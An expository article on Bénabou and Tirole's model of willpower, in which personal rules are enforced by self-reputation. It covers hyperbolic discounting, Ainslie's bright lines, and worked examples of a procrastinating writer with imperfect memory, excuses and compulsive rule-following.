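# Bénabou and Tirole's theory of willpower: personal rules enforced by self-reputation

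## Time inconsistency, personal rules and Ainslie's bright lines

Bénabou and Tirole's theory of willpower is an economic account of how people keep promises to themselves. The usual example is a diet. Suppose someone resolves to eat no dessert for three months, with nobody else enforcing the resolution, and on the third evening a host serves cake. One slice will barely affect the dieter's weight, so the dieter could eat it "just this once" and resume the diet in the morning. But the same reasoning will apply equally well to the next cake.

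In *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004), the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole try to explain why people nonetheless often refuse the slice. They use the term personal rule for a self-imposed policy that no outside party enforces, such as a diet, a monthly savings target or five written pages a day. They propose that people do not know how strong their own will is and judge it by what they have done, so a lapse can make them lose the confidence they need for the next attempt. They built this theory on the work of the psychiatrist George Ainslie, who had already explained much of how personal rules operate.

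### Preferences that reverse

Diets need enforcement because people often want something different at the table from what they wanted when they resolved to diet. Economists call it time inconsistency when a person prefers one option in advance and another at the moment of choice, despite having learned nothing new in between.

*Breakdown of Will* (Scott-Kakures 2002), a review of Ainslie's 2001 book of the same title, quotes his demonstration of time inconsistency with imaginary checks. Ainslie asks a roomful of people to choose between a $100 check they can cash at once and a $200 check they cannot cash for three years. More than half usually take the $100. He then offers $100 in six years or $200 in nine, and almost everyone picks the $200. The second choice is the first with six years added to both dates, so anyone who gives both answers can expect to change their mind as the dates approach.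 A show of hands about imaginary money is weak evidence, but choices about snacks show the same pattern. *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (Laibson 2018) describes an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which 74 percent of subjects chose fruit over chocolate for the following week, while 70 percent chose chocolate for the same day.

Whether a person's preference reverses depends on how they discount delayed rewards, that is, how much less they value a reward when they have to wait for it. Standard economic models use exponential discounting, in which every period of waiting multiplies the value by the same factor δ (delta), a number somewhat below 1. Three extra years then reduce the value of the $200 by the same proportion whether they begin today or in six years, so the ranking of the two checks never changes.

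Quasi-hyperbolic discounting keeps δ and adds a second factor, β (beta), also below 1, which applies once to everything that is not immediate. Rewards now, one period away, two periods away and so on have weights 1, βδ, βδ² and so on. Laibson used this formula to study saving in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), and a later lecture of his illustrates the effect of β. Suppose an effort e costs e²/2 when the person makes it and brings a benefit of e afterwards, with δ = 1. When the person plans in advance, cost and benefit are both in the future, so β shrinks them equally and the best plan is e = 1. When it is time to work, only the benefit is still in the future, so the person maximizes βe − e²/2 and chooses e = β. If β is one half, they do half the work they planned. Bénabou and Tirole treat β as the strength of a person's will.

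Hyperbolic discounting, the version Ainslie favors, came out of experiments on animals and people. A reward of size A after a delay D is worth A/(1 + kD), where k measures impatience. Value falls steeply at short delays and then levels off. In *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, Ainslie and Monterosso report that this formula fits observed choices among delayed rewards substantially better than the exponential curve that economists usually assume, except in financial planning, where the exponential curve often works well.

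With illustrative values for the constants, the three formulas give these present values, in dollars, for Ainslie's checks:

| Discounting | $100 now | $200 in 3 years | $100 in 6 years | $200 in 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (δ = 0.95) | 100 | 171 | 74 | 126 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic (β = 0.5, δ = 0.95) | 100 | 86 | 37 | 63 |
| Hyperbolic (k = 0.5) | 100 | 80 | 25 | 36 |

The exponential discounter takes the $200 both times. The other two take the $100 when it is available immediately and the $200 when both checks are far in the future.

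### External commitments and personal rules

A person who foresees a reversal can remove the tempting option in advance or attach a penalty to it. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast before the ship reached the Sirens. The economist Robert Strotz remarked in 1956 that people will even pay for such arrangements, and Laibson argued that much ordinary wealth also restrains people, since a house or a pension is hard to spend on impulse. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested the demand for such restraints with a bank in the Philippines. They offered 710 randomly chosen clients a savings account that restricted access to the money, and 202 opened one. A year later, average balances among everyone who had received the offer, including those who declined it, had risen by 81 percentage points relative to the control group.

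People can evade external commitments. In Scott-Kakures's example, a smoker who has told every friend that they are quitting may take long solitary drives in the country to smoke. Choosing an effective commitment also takes self-knowledge. In *When Commitment Fails*, John argues that commitment contracts help people who fully foresee their own weakness but can harm those who foresee it only in part, because they underestimate how strong a commitment they need and sign contracts that they then break.

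Ainslie and Monterosso suggest that such techniques are better described as removing the need for willpower. A personal rule leaves the temptation in place. In the definition that Bénabou and Tirole take from Ainslie's 1992 book *Picoeconomics*, it lets people resist impulses while "both attracted by them and able to pursue them." Leaving a credit card at home is an external commitment. Paying cash while carrying the card is a personal rule, and so is keeping the rent money in a separate envelope that its owner could open at any time. Both rules work only if the person still finds it worthwhile to keep the resolution when tempted.

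### Ainslie's bargain between successive selves

Ainslie's explanation begins with how a person values a series of rewards together. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control*, considers four rewards of 10 each, the first 10 time units away and the rest following at intervals of 10. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.9, the first reward is worth 10/(1 + 0.9 × 10), or 1.0. The next three are worth 0.526, 0.357 and 0.270, for a total of 2.15. An exponential discounter who also values the first reward at 1.0 (δ = 0.794 per time unit) values the others at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, for a total of only 1.11. With ten rewards, the hyperbolic total rises to 3.08, while the exponential total is still 1.11.

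Suppose we add a temptation to Ainslie's figures, so that on each of the four occasions the person can have 1.5 immediately instead of waiting 10 time units for the 10. On a single occasion the person gives in, because the delayed 10 is worth only 1.0 now. Over the whole series, however, a hyperbolic discounter values the four small rewards at 1.78 and the four large ones at 2.15, and so would choose to wait if they had to settle all four choices at once. The steep exponential discounter would still give in, because summing raises both values in the same proportion, to 1.67 for giving in and 1.11 for waiting. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting can also favor patience over a series, as Ainslie concedes, but only when δ is close to 1, and he thinks people have to learn that degree of patience.

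But the person doesn't have to settle all four choices at once. They could take the 1.5 now and plan to wait on the other three occasions. That plan is worth 2.65, more than always waiting and far more than always indulging. It is the dieter's "just this once." On the second occasion, however, the best plan is again to indulge now and wait later, so someone who keeps adopting it takes the small reward every time.

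Ainslie's solution depends on how people predict their own behavior. People who have broken a few resolutions know their plans are unreliable, so their best evidence of how they will handle the next temptation is how they handle this one. A dieter who understands this can't believe in a plan to eat cake tonight and abstain from then on, because eating the cake is a reason to expect more cake. Without that plan, which was worth 2.65, the dieter compares 2.15 for waiting with 1.78 for giving in, and waits. People choose partly based on what they expect of themselves, then revise that expectation based on what they choose, which Ainslie calls recursive self-prediction.

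A personal rule can hold even if today's choice does not fully determine later ones. In the example, giving in now gains the person 0.5. The three remaining occasions are worth 1.15 if the person waits each time and 0.28 if they never do, a difference of 0.87. Resisting is therefore worthwhile if a lapse would cut the probability of later restraint by more than about 57 percentage points. In a series of ten choices, a cut of about 31 points is enough, so a rule with many occasions ahead of it can hold with a weaker link between choices.

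Ainslie describes the situation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma among a person's successive selves. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. When the same parties meet repeatedly, fear of retaliation can sustain cooperation. A future self has no motive to punish a past one, so Ainslie replaces retaliation with discouragement. A recovering alcoholic who takes a drink risks losing her belief that she will stay sober, and without that belief she has little reason to refuse the next drink.

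### Bright lines and Monterosso's problem

The bargain works only if the person can tell which choices belong to the series. An alcoholic might reason that a drink on New Year's Eve will not affect her sobriety during the rest of the year. She may be right, but she could use the same argument on her birthday or any Saturday. Her best protection is what Ainslie calls a bright line, a boundary so clear that she cannot explain away crossing it. The boundary between some drinking and none is such a line. Dieters have no equivalent, because everyone has to eat, and no diet stands out enough to keep them from swapping it for another after a meal. Ainslie and Monterosso point out that a dieter eating a sandwich may not know whether they will later count it as a lapse. On this view, the strength of a temptation depends less on how close the food is than on how easily the dieter can call eating it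 an exception.

Ainslie supports the point with success rates from separate studies. He reports that most smokers eventually quit for good and about half of alcoholics recover, while five percent of overweight dieters achieve lasting weight loss. This ordering fits the idea that bright lines matter, but the comparison is loose. Stopping a behavior and losing weight are different measures of success, and hunger makes dieting harder however clear the rule is.

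His argument that the present choice matters as a test case rests more heavily on a thought experiment called Monterosso's problem, which he traces to Monterosso and Ainslie's *Beyond discounting* (1999). A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette, and an angel tells her that from tomorrow she will smoke a pack a day, whatever she does now. Turning down the cigarette then seems pointless. If the angel instead says that after today she will never smoke again, whatever she does now, turning it down still seems pointless, because one cigarette will do her hardly any harm. Ainslie holds that the same is true of any fixed amount of future smoking in between, so she has a reason to make the effort only while her future smoking is in doubt. In the terms of the numerical example, the angel has reduced the effect of a lapse on later restraint to zero, so no later loss offsets the immediate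 gain of 0.5.

Ainslie's example doesn't fully support his conclusion that the cigarette matters as a precedent and not through any physical effect on later choices. By fixing her future smoking, the angel also prevents tonight's cigarette from feeding a chemical dependence that would cause more smoking later. The example shows that abstaining tonight is worth the trouble only because it is connected to what she does afterwards, and the connection could be physical, psychological or both. In Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's theory of rational addiction, the connection is physical because past consumption builds up a stock that makes further consumption more likely. Bénabou and Tirole object that this stock runs down during abstinence, so it can't easily explain why people often relapse after abstaining for a long time. A chemical stock also doesn't explain why missing one month's savings target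 should make missing the next more likely.

A psychological connection between past and present choices also needs explaining. Scott-Kakures, drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman, asks why having abstained yesterday should give anyone a reason to abstain today. A person who consults their own record to find out what they will do seems to be predicting their behavior when they should be deciding it.

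Bénabou and Tirole ask why misbehaving today should make misbehaving tomorrow more likely. They find Ainslie "elusive" on this point, but think that what he wrote in 1992 suggests "uncertainty and learning about the strength of one's own will." The passage they cite describes a person who is "genuinely ignorant of what his future choices will be" and has little to go on except past conduct. Ainslie wrote there that the current choice sways such a person most if they have given in often enough to know that self-control is a problem but not so often that they have lost hope. Someone who knew exactly how strong their will was would learn nothing about it from eating a slice of cake, so eating it could set no precedent. Bénabou and Tirole therefore assume that people do not know the strength of their own will, and that each later self infers it from what the earlier ones did.

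## How fear of losing faith in oneself can enforce a rule

Bénabou and Tirole model one person over two periods, which could be two days. In an earlier essay, *Self-Knowledge and Self-Regulation* (2001), they give the example of a procrastinating writer who each morning either takes the day off or starts work on a book. Starting is fairly easy. The harder choice, whether to carry on or give up, comes in the afternoon, when the writer is tired and bored.

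Each day can end in one of three ways. The letters below are Bénabou and Tirole's, and the numbers are illustrative.

| Outcome | Payoff | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Take the day off | a, immediately | 1 |
| Start work, then give up | b, later | 2 |
| Start work and persevere | B later, at a cost of c in the afternoon | 6 − 3 = 3 |

The evening before, the writer would most like to persevere the next day and least like to take the day off, but two temptations get in the way.

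### The morning and afternoon temptations

In the morning, the writer gives everything that comes later a weight of γ (gamma), which is at most 1. The immediate pleasure of a day off, *a*, is therefore as attractive as a later payoff of *a*/γ. If γ is 0.4, a day off worth 1 matches a later payoff of 2.5.

In the afternoon, the weight on later payoffs is β, the writer's strength of will, so the immediate cost c feels like c/β. Persevering raises the later payoff from 2 to 6, a gain of 4. For a strong-willed writer with β = 0.9, a cost of 3 feels like 3.33, and persevering is worthwhile. For a weak-willed writer with β = 2/3, the same cost feels like 4.5, so the writer gives up unless there is another reason to persevere.

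Writers know their γ but learn their β only when they reach the afternoon. Until then, they assign probability ρ to being strong-willed, and this belief is their self-reputation. The model also has an ordinary discount factor δ between the two days, which is 1 in the example. Bénabou and Tirole expect the later temptation to be more intense, which would make β smaller than γ. The example reverses this order, but the results below do not depend on the order.

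### Forgetting the craving, remembering the lapse

By the end of the first afternoon, the writer knows how strong the temptation felt and so knows β. If that knowledge lasted until morning, a lapse could not damage their self-reputation. Bénabou and Tirole therefore assume that people cannot later recall directly what they felt but may still remember what they did.

Bénabou and Tirole give two reasons why people remember past actions better than past cravings. First, a craving is hard to recall accurately in a calm mood, so people learn less by asking themselves how much they craved a cigarette yesterday than by asking whether they smoked it. Second, people want to remember themselves as strong-willed, and it is easier to misremember a feeling than an action, which often leaves physical traces. The assumption that people completely forget a craving overnight is a simplification. The argument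 requires only that they remember it too poorly to be sure from that memory how strong-willed they were.

Memory for actions is imperfect too. A writer who gives up remembers the lapse the next day with probability λ (lambda). Otherwise, the day seems in retrospect like one on which they persevered. A writer who perseveres never falsely remembers a lapse. Because writers know this, they trust a clean record less when lapses are easy to forget.

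Bénabou and Tirole treat the person at each decision as a separate player and look for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each self does the best it can given its beliefs, and those beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever it applies. They solve the model backwards, from the second day to the first.

### The second day

On the second afternoon, the writer has no future reputation to protect, so the strong-willed type perseveres and the weak-willed type gives up. That morning, trying is worth B − c to the strong-willed and b to the weak-willed. The writer is indifferent between trying and taking the day off at the level of confidence ρ* where

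ρ*(B − c) + (1 − ρ*)b = a/γ.

In the example, 3ρ* + 2(1 − ρ*) = 2.5, so ρ* is 0.5. A writer who is less than 50% confident of being strong-willed takes the day off.

This partly answers Scott-Kakures's complaint about people who predict their behavior when they should be deciding it. The writer does decide in the morning, but whether starting is worthwhile depends on what they will do in the afternoon, when their preferences will have changed. It is reasonable for the writer to predict that later behavior.

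On the first day, the writer would consider it a mistake to stay away on the second day because of low confidence. Even a weak-willed writer gets 2 from starting and giving up, compared with 1 from a day off. So on the first day, the writer wants to be confident on the second day, whether or not that confidence is justified.

### The first day

A strong-willed writer perseveres on the first afternoon even without thinking about tomorrow. A weak-willed writer does so only if

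c/β − (B − b) ≤ δλ × (the value of the reputation that a remembered lapse would destroy).

The left side is the amount by which persevering is worse than giving up, leaving reputation aside, which is 4.5 − 4 = 0.5. The right side reflects the fear of losing that reputation. A remembered lapse proves that the writer is weak-willed, because the strong-willed never lapse. The writer would then take the second day off, which is worth 1. With their reputation intact they might try, which is worth 2 to them even though they would give up in the afternoon. The reputation is therefore worth at most b − a = 1, and the fear of losing it adds at most λ to the value of persevering. If λ is below 0.5, this is too little to offset the shortfall, and every weak-willed writer who starts work gives up.

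The incentive depends on b being greater than a. If half a day's work were worth less than a day off, a weak-willed writer would want to know tomorrow that they are weak-willed, so that they could stay away from the desk. Some projects are like this, such as a business that takes years of its founder's time and then fails. Bénabou and Tirole attribute this restriction to their assumption that each person's willpower is fixed. If someone who is weak-willed today might be strong-willed tomorrow, they can have a reason to protect their reputation even when b is less than a. If willpower is fixed, the theory fits diets and writing, where partial effort is better than none, more easily than all-or-nothing projects.

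Bénabou and Tirole's Proposition 1 covers the case where λ is high enough for reputation to matter. They assume that remembering a lapse never raises a person's confidence and that a clean record never lowers it. This rules out an odd equilibrium in which everyone gives up because perseverance would look like a bad sign. Only one equilibrium remains, and behavior in it depends on the person's initial confidence.

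When confidence is ρ* or more, the threat of losing it is enough to make the weak-willed always persevere on the first day. Since everyone perseveres, doing so reveals nothing about the writer's willpower, and their confidence stays high enough for them to try again.

With middling confidence, the weak-willed persevere only some of the time. Suppose ρ is 1/3 and the writer never forgets a lapse. If the weak-willed always persevered, confidence would remain at 1/3 after a day of perseverance. The writer would take the second day off anyway, so the weak-willed would have no reason to make the effort. If the weak-willed always gave up, a day of perseverance would prove that the writer was strong-willed. The writer would then be certain to try on the second day, so a weak-willed writer would persevere, because doing so would gain them 1, which is more than the 0.5 they need.

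The pattern is consistent only if weak-willed writers persevere half the time. Of six such writers, the two strong-willed ones persevere, and so do two of the four weak-willed ones. A writer who remembers persevering therefore has an even chance of being strong-willed, which is just enough to make that writer indifferent about trying again. Writers with this memory try again half the time, which makes a clean record worth exactly 0.5 to a weak-willed writer.

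If confidence is so low that even a clean record could not raise it to ρ*, the weak-willed always give up. If confidence is below a further cutoff, the writer doesn't start work on the first day. In the example, this cutoff is 1/7 when λ is 1.

### Confidence and memory

The table shows how often a weak-willed writer perseveres on the first day of the example.

| Initial confidence (ρ) | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.6 |
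|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.06 | does not start |
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every writer in the table has the same strength of will, β = 2/3. The more confident ones control themselves better because they have more to lose. Confidence helps even when it is mistaken, but this too depends on b being greater than a. Otherwise, overconfident writers would take on projects they would do better to skip.

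The two-day model probably understates the effect. Bénabou and Tirole note that over a longer horizon, each lapse would put many days of self-restraint at risk, as in Ainslie's series of rewards.

Better memory for lapses also makes weak-willed people persevere more often. This suggests a purpose for rules such as keeping the rent money in a separate envelope. Opening the envelope is no harder than spending from a general fund, but the owner is more likely to remember it.

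More self-control on the first day does not always leave the writer better off. Bénabou and Tirole show that people do better when they remember every lapse than when they remember none, but they leave open whether each improvement in memory helps. In the example, better memory can lower the payoff. For a writer with confidence of 1/3, the expected payoff over both days, measured without either bias, is 4.17 if λ is 1 and 4.28 if λ is 0.6. A writer with the poorer memory gives up more often on the first day, but after a day with no remembered lapse, they try again 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a writer who remembers everything. If λ falls below 0.5, a writer with this confidence does not try on either day, and the expected payoff drops to 2.

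### When outside control helps and when it harms

Suppose an editor supervises the writer throughout the first day and makes them finish. The writer learns nothing about their own willpower, because a weak-willed writer would have finished too. If their confidence was 1/3 that morning, it is still 1/3 on the second day, when the editor is gone, and they don't try. An unsupervised writer who remembers no lapse has confidence of 0.5 on the second day and tries half the time.

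Whether the editor does more good than harm depends on the writer's initial confidence. With λ = 1 and the same measure of payoffs, a supervised writer with confidence below one half gets 3 on the first day and 1 on the second, for a total of 4. An unsupervised writer can expect a total of 3.7 with confidence of 0.2 and 4.17 with confidence of 1/3. Supervision therefore helps when confidence is below 2/7 and does harm when it is between 2/7 and one half. Above one half, supervision makes no difference, because the writer would persevere on the first day and try again on the second anyway.

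These results assume that the writer knows the editor was responsible. Someone who mistook supervised work for their own achievement might gain confidence from it. Bénabou and Tirole argue that people who have lost the chance to build confidence will seek more outside control, and that expecting such control weakens self-discipline in the meantime because reputation becomes less valuable. Their account also allows for relapses, which they cited as a problem for Becker and Murphy's theory. Enforced abstinence may reduce physical dependence, but it gives the person no evidence that they can abstain unaided.

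Restrictions that people choose for themselves can have a similar effect. *Learning Self-Control* (Ali, 2011) shows this with a diner who picks a restaurant each evening. One restaurant serves only fish, which is healthier. The other also serves steak, which is occasionally the better choice. The diner learns about their self-control only at the second restaurant. After ordering steak too often, a diner who is in fact good at resisting it may switch permanently to the fish restaurant and never find out. People can't overrate their self-control forever, because those who do keep exposing themselves to temptation.

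The part of Ali's diner that orders the meal is short-sighted and ignores what anyone will infer from the order, so the diner isn't protecting a reputation. The problem of missing evidence therefore arises even without Bénabou and Tirole's account of why people resist. Ali also finds that partial restrictions, such as a penalty for giving in, can let people learn the full truth about their self-control if the range of restrictions is rich enough. An editor who offered a bonus for finishing might therefore do less damage than one who locked the door.

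### Rules without uncertainty about willpower

A personal rule could also hold for someone who knows exactly how strong their will is. Suppose the writer knows β and faces the same choice every day, with no final day. They might work each afternoon because they expect a single lapse to lead to a long spell of idleness. Laibson analyzed self-control as this kind of repeated game in his 1994 doctoral dissertation, and the game is similar to Ainslie's prisoner's dilemma among successive selves.

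Bénabou and Tirole have two objections to this approach. First, such games have infinitely many equilibria, so the theory does not predict which rule a person will follow, or whether they will follow one at all. Second, the threat of idleness after a lapse is fragile. The writer learns nothing new from lapsing, so the next morning they could readopt the old rule and skip the idleness, which economists call renegotiation. A writer who foresees this has little to fear from lapsing. But when people are uncertain about their willpower, a remembered lapse changes what they believe about themselves, and a new resolution does not restore the earlier belief.

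In *Poverty and Self-Control*, Bernheim, Ray and Yeltekin (2012) study saving with a repeated game in which the person knows their own present bias (β). The worst credible punishment for breaking a rule is one period of heavy spending, followed by a return to the best path the person can sustain. They examine every equilibrium to find how much self-control is possible at each level of wealth. When time inconsistency is moderate, people with few assets can't sustain any rule that would let them accumulate more, while richer people can.

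Bernheim, Ray and Yeltekin (2015), in their *Supplement to "Poverty and Self-Control"*, answer the objection about renegotiation with an idea they find in Ainslie's work from 1975. People may revise a rule for future occasions but not for the present one, because a last-minute revision looks too much like a lapse. A one-period binge used as punishment survives this test, since by the next period the person is back on the best path and has nothing to revise. But the reply assumes that people will treat last-minute revisions as lapses. Someone who could talk themselves out of the punishment could perhaps also persuade themselves that a last-minute revision isn't a lapse.

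Bernheim and colleagues also dispute Bénabou and Tirole's reading of Ainslie. They grant that some passages describe people predicting their behavior from evidence, but in others Ainslie describes people deliberately linking a set of choices so that they keep to all of them or none. His numerical example about going to bed on time involves no uncertainty about preferences.

A lapse can also have a lasting effect without teaching people anything about their willpower. In Dong's *Addiction and Bright-line Rules* (2025), people know their β, and past consumption of a drug increases the desire for more. Their behavior depends only on how much past consumption has built up. Someone who starts with little can keep consumption low by treating a certain level as a bright line, and crossing it leads to permanently heavy use. This explanation suits cigarettes better than a missed savings target, although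 Dong argues that the analysis extends to habits such as saving and exercise.

Dong's model can have several equilibria, some with a bright line and some without. Bénabou and Tirole's has the advantage of a single equilibrium, but only if resisting is equally hard every day. When the difficulty varies and people can make excuses for their lapses, the same person may be able to sustain either a strict rule or a lenient one.

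## Exceptions, excuses and compulsive rule-following

Sometimes there is a good reason to break a rule. Someone who jogs every day should stay in during a storm, and a dieter whose host has made a special dessert would be rude to refuse it. But the next day, the dieter may wonder whether they ate it because of the occasion or because their will is weak.

Bénabou and Tirole bring this question into their model by letting the cost of persevering vary. Suppose 80 percent of the writer's afternoons are ordinary, with a cost of 3 as before. The other 20 percent are hard, perhaps because of a headache, and have a cost of 4.5. The writer now always remembers giving up but may not remember how hard the day was. With probability ν (nu), the reliability of attribution, they recall that an ordinary day was ordinary. Otherwise they can't rule out that it was hard, so they have an excuse. They never mistake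 a hard day for an ordinary one.

A strong-willed writer who perseveres only on ordinary days can expect 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8 from trying, less than the earlier 3. The confidence needed to try on the second day therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.625. For the first day, Bénabou and Tirole consider only writers who have already started work.

### Four rules

| Rule | Strong-willed, ordinary day | Strong-willed, hard day | Weak-willed, ordinary day | Weak-willed, hard day |
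|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive | perseveres | gives up | gives up | gives up |
| Flexible | perseveres | gives up | perseveres | gives up |
| Bright line | perseveres | perseveres | perseveres | gives up |
| Compulsive | perseveres | perseveres | gives up | gives up |

Under the impulsive rule, both types act as they would if they had no reputation to protect. The flexible rule is often the best of the four, because it makes the weak-willed work on ordinary days and lets everyone rest on hard ones.

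The weak-willed writer from the earlier example, with β = 2/3, may again keep working on an ordinary day out of fear for their reputation. The flexible rule holds if the writer reliably remembers the circumstances and their confidence is above 0.625, because giving up on an ordinary day would prove that they are weak-willed.

If any lapse can be excused (ν = 0), the flexible rule fails. A weak-willed writer could give up on an ordinary day and later blame a headache. Since everyone gives up on hard days under this rule, the excuse would fully protect the writer's reputation.

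A bright line can still hold. The strong-willed persevere even with a headache, so a headache is no excuse, and the writer doesn't need to remember whether they had one. But the strong-willed then also work on days when they should rest. Persevering on a hard day lowers the immediate payoff by 4.5 and raises the later payoff by only 4, a net loss of 0.5 in cool judgment. For a writer who is 70 percent confident of being strong-willed, switching from the impulsive rule to a bright line adds 0.24 to the expected first-day payoff by preventing lapses on ordinary days and subtracts 0.07 through needless effort on hard ones.

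In Dong's model of addiction, an unexpected craving is more likely to break a bright line that permits some consumption than one that requires abstinence. Someone who allows themselves some consumption is typically indifferent between stopping at their limit and bingeing, so even a slightly stronger craving makes them binge. If they clearly preferred to stop, they would respond to a small slip by cutting back, and the threat of a binge would not be credible. Small shocks generally don't break complete abstinence, because a person can clearly prefer abstaining when later restraint can't fully undo a first lapse.

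### How a rule becomes compulsive

If the weak-willed type has a β of 0.5, the ordinary cost of 3 feels like 6, which exceeds the gain of 4 by 2. A reputation worth at most 1 can't make up the difference, so a weak-willed writer gives up every day.

The strong-willed writer may still persevere on hard days. With β = 0.9, the cost of 4.5 feels like 5, 1 more than the gain. But if giving up would make the writer look weak-willed, they would take the second day off and get 1 instead of the 2.8 that trying would have brought. They persevere because this loss of 1.8 outweighs the shortfall of 1. Such a rule is compulsive, because it has the drawbacks of a bright line without its benefit.

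The writer's β is below 1, and they overwork because they fear concluding tomorrow that it is even lower. But they would seem to overvalue the future to someone who saw only the first day, because accepting a loss of 4.5 now for a later gain of 4 makes sense only with a β of at least 1.125.

Because the writer will judge a lapse harshly, persevering is sensible even when considered calmly. It brings 1.5 on the hard day and 2.8 on the next, for a total of 4.3, while giving up brings 2 and then 1, for a total of 3. The harm comes from the harsh judgment, since a strong-willed writer who could give up on a hard day and keep their confidence would get 4.8.

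Bénabou and Tirole illustrate their model of compulsive rule-following with misers, workaholics and people with anorexia, but present no clinical data to support these examples. They quote the psychologists Baumeister, Heatherton and Tice, who suggest that people with obsessions and compulsions may seek rigid structure because they feel unable to control themselves.

Current clinical definitions only partly fit the examples. DSM-5-TR, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, defines compulsions as repetitive acts, such as hand-washing or checking, that a person feels driven to perform, usually to relieve anxiety or prevent something dreaded. The miser and the workaholic more closely resemble people with obsessive-compulsive personality disorder, whose criteria include rigidity, miserly spending and devotion to work at the expense of leisure. But in the manual, misers hoard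 money against future catastrophes, while the miser in the model fears becoming a spendthrift. The criteria for anorexia include judging oneself too heavily by weight or shape, which loosely fits the theory, but also a distorted experience of one's own body, which is not part of the model.

In Dong's model, people know their own willpower, yet fear of crossing a bright line can still produce extreme restraint. Like Bénabou and Tirole, Dong gives anorexia as an example. Such restraint therefore does not by itself show that people are uncertain about their willpower.

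### Committing in advance to indulgence

If people sometimes follow rules too strictly, they might want to commit themselves to indulgence. In *Self-Control for the Righteous*, Kivetz and Simonson (2002) asked airport travelers which of two prizes they would want if they won a lottery. Twenty-five percent chose a massage or facial worth $70 over $80 in cash, although the cash could have paid for the treatment. Only 9 percent of another group chose $70 of grocery credit over the same cash. Yet 63 percent of a third group preferred the grocery credit to the massage or facial. People who chose luxuries over cash typically said they would otherwise have spent the money on necessities.

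In a lottery with real prizes, 18 percent of women chose a spa treatment over a slightly larger sum of cash when the drawing was a week away, and 36 percent did so when it was 14 weeks away. Unlike the dieter, these women were more likely to choose indulgence when it was further away. The delay had no significant effect in versions with hypothetical prizes. *Repenting Hyperopia* reports that people increasingly regret choosing work over pleasure as time passes, because their guilt about indulgence fades while the feeling of having missed out persists.

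Bénabou and Tirole cite the lottery results as evidence that personal rules can be too strict. The results support that claim better than they support the model's explanation for it. Kivetz and Simonson attribute the choices to guilt and the difficulty of justifying a luxury, and their experiments did not test whether people feared looking weak-willed to themselves. Also, in the model only strong-willed people restrain themselves too much, but *Seize the Day! Encouraging Indulgence for the Hyperopic Consumer* finds that an aversion to indulgence is distinct from high self-control.

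### Forgiving or condemning a lapse

Whether a strong-willed writer must work on hard days depends on how they will interpret a lapse the next morning, and more than one interpretation can be correct. If writers condemn every lapse, the strong-willed ones work even on hard days. Only weak-willed writers then lapse, which justifies the condemnation. If writers forgive a lapse whenever the day may have been hard, the strong-willed ones rest on hard days. A lapse is then weaker evidence of a weak will, which may justify forgiving it.

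In the example, the condemning interpretation can be self-sustaining at any level of confidence, but the forgiving one is self-sustaining only if the writer is confident enough. Suppose 100 writers are each 80 percent confident that they are strong-willed, and 80 of them are. Suppose also that any lapse can be excused. Under the forgiving interpretation, the 16 strong-willed writers who have a hard day give up, and so do all 20 weak-willed writers. Of these 36, only 44 percent are strong-willed, so a writer who remembers a lapse falls below the 62.5 percent confidence needed to try again. The forgiving interpretation therefore fails, and the strong-willed have to persevere. If 90 of the 100 were strong-willed, 18 of the 28 who gave up would be strong-willed, or 64 percent, and the forgiving interpretation would work.

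Bénabou and Tirole, in *Technical Appendix for "Willpower and Personal Rules"*, derive the minimum confidence for the forgiving interpretation:

ρ* / [ρ* + (1 − ρ*)χ], where χ = (1 − π)/(1 − πν).

Here ρ* is the confidence needed to try again (0.625), π is the probability of an ordinary day (0.8), and χ (chi) is the probability that a day the writer remembers as possibly hard really was hard.

| Reliability of attribution (ν) | Credibility of an excuse (χ) | Minimum confidence for forgiveness |
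|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.89 |

Proposition 2 covers the case of perfectly reliable attribution. If both types give up on hard days, a writer learns nothing about their will from a hard-day lapse. If their confidence in their will is above 0.625, they try again anyway. Below 0.625, they would take the second day off unless they had evidence that their will was strong. A strong-willed writer can provide that evidence by persevering on a hard day, which a weak-willed writer would never find worthwhile, whatever it did for their reputation. Compulsion is therefore the only robust outcome below 0.625, so the model predicts more of it among people who doubt their willpower.

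Where forgiveness is possible, both types do better with it than under the compulsive rule, but the model does not predict which interpretation a person will adopt. Bénabou and Tirole identify the better equilibrium but take no position on whether people can coordinate on it with their later selves. Their theory can have up to three equilibria, a milder version of the multiplicity problem they saw in repeated games.

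### Easy excuses

Proposition 3 covers the opposite case, in which any lapse can be excused. Easy excuses make compulsion more likely among the strong-willed. A strong-willed writer with confidence of 0.8 can rest on hard days if they trust their memory of the circumstances. If they don't, they have to keep working on those days too, because they won't later believe even a true excuse.

Easy excuses have the opposite effect on the weak-willed. Suppose the weak-willed type's β is 2/3 again and the cost on hard days rises to 6, so that even the strong-willed always give up on those days. With reliable attribution and confidence above 0.625, the weak-willed always persevere on ordinary days. When any lapse can be excused, they persevere on 90 percent of ordinary days if their confidence is 0.7, on 65 percent if it is 0.8, and never if it is above 0.89. Confidence strengthened self-control in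 the model without excuses, but here it weakens it, because confident people more readily believe their own excuses. Bénabou and Tirole present the contrast between the two types as a new and testable prediction.

Bénabou and Tirole also argue that a compulsive person may gain by forgetting lapses. In the earlier compulsive example, with confidence of 0.8 and no reliable way to check excuses, the writer's expected payoff from the compulsive rule is 5.0 over the two days, measured without either bias. If the writer forgot every lapse, they could give up whenever they liked and still try again the next day, for an expected payoff of 5.28.

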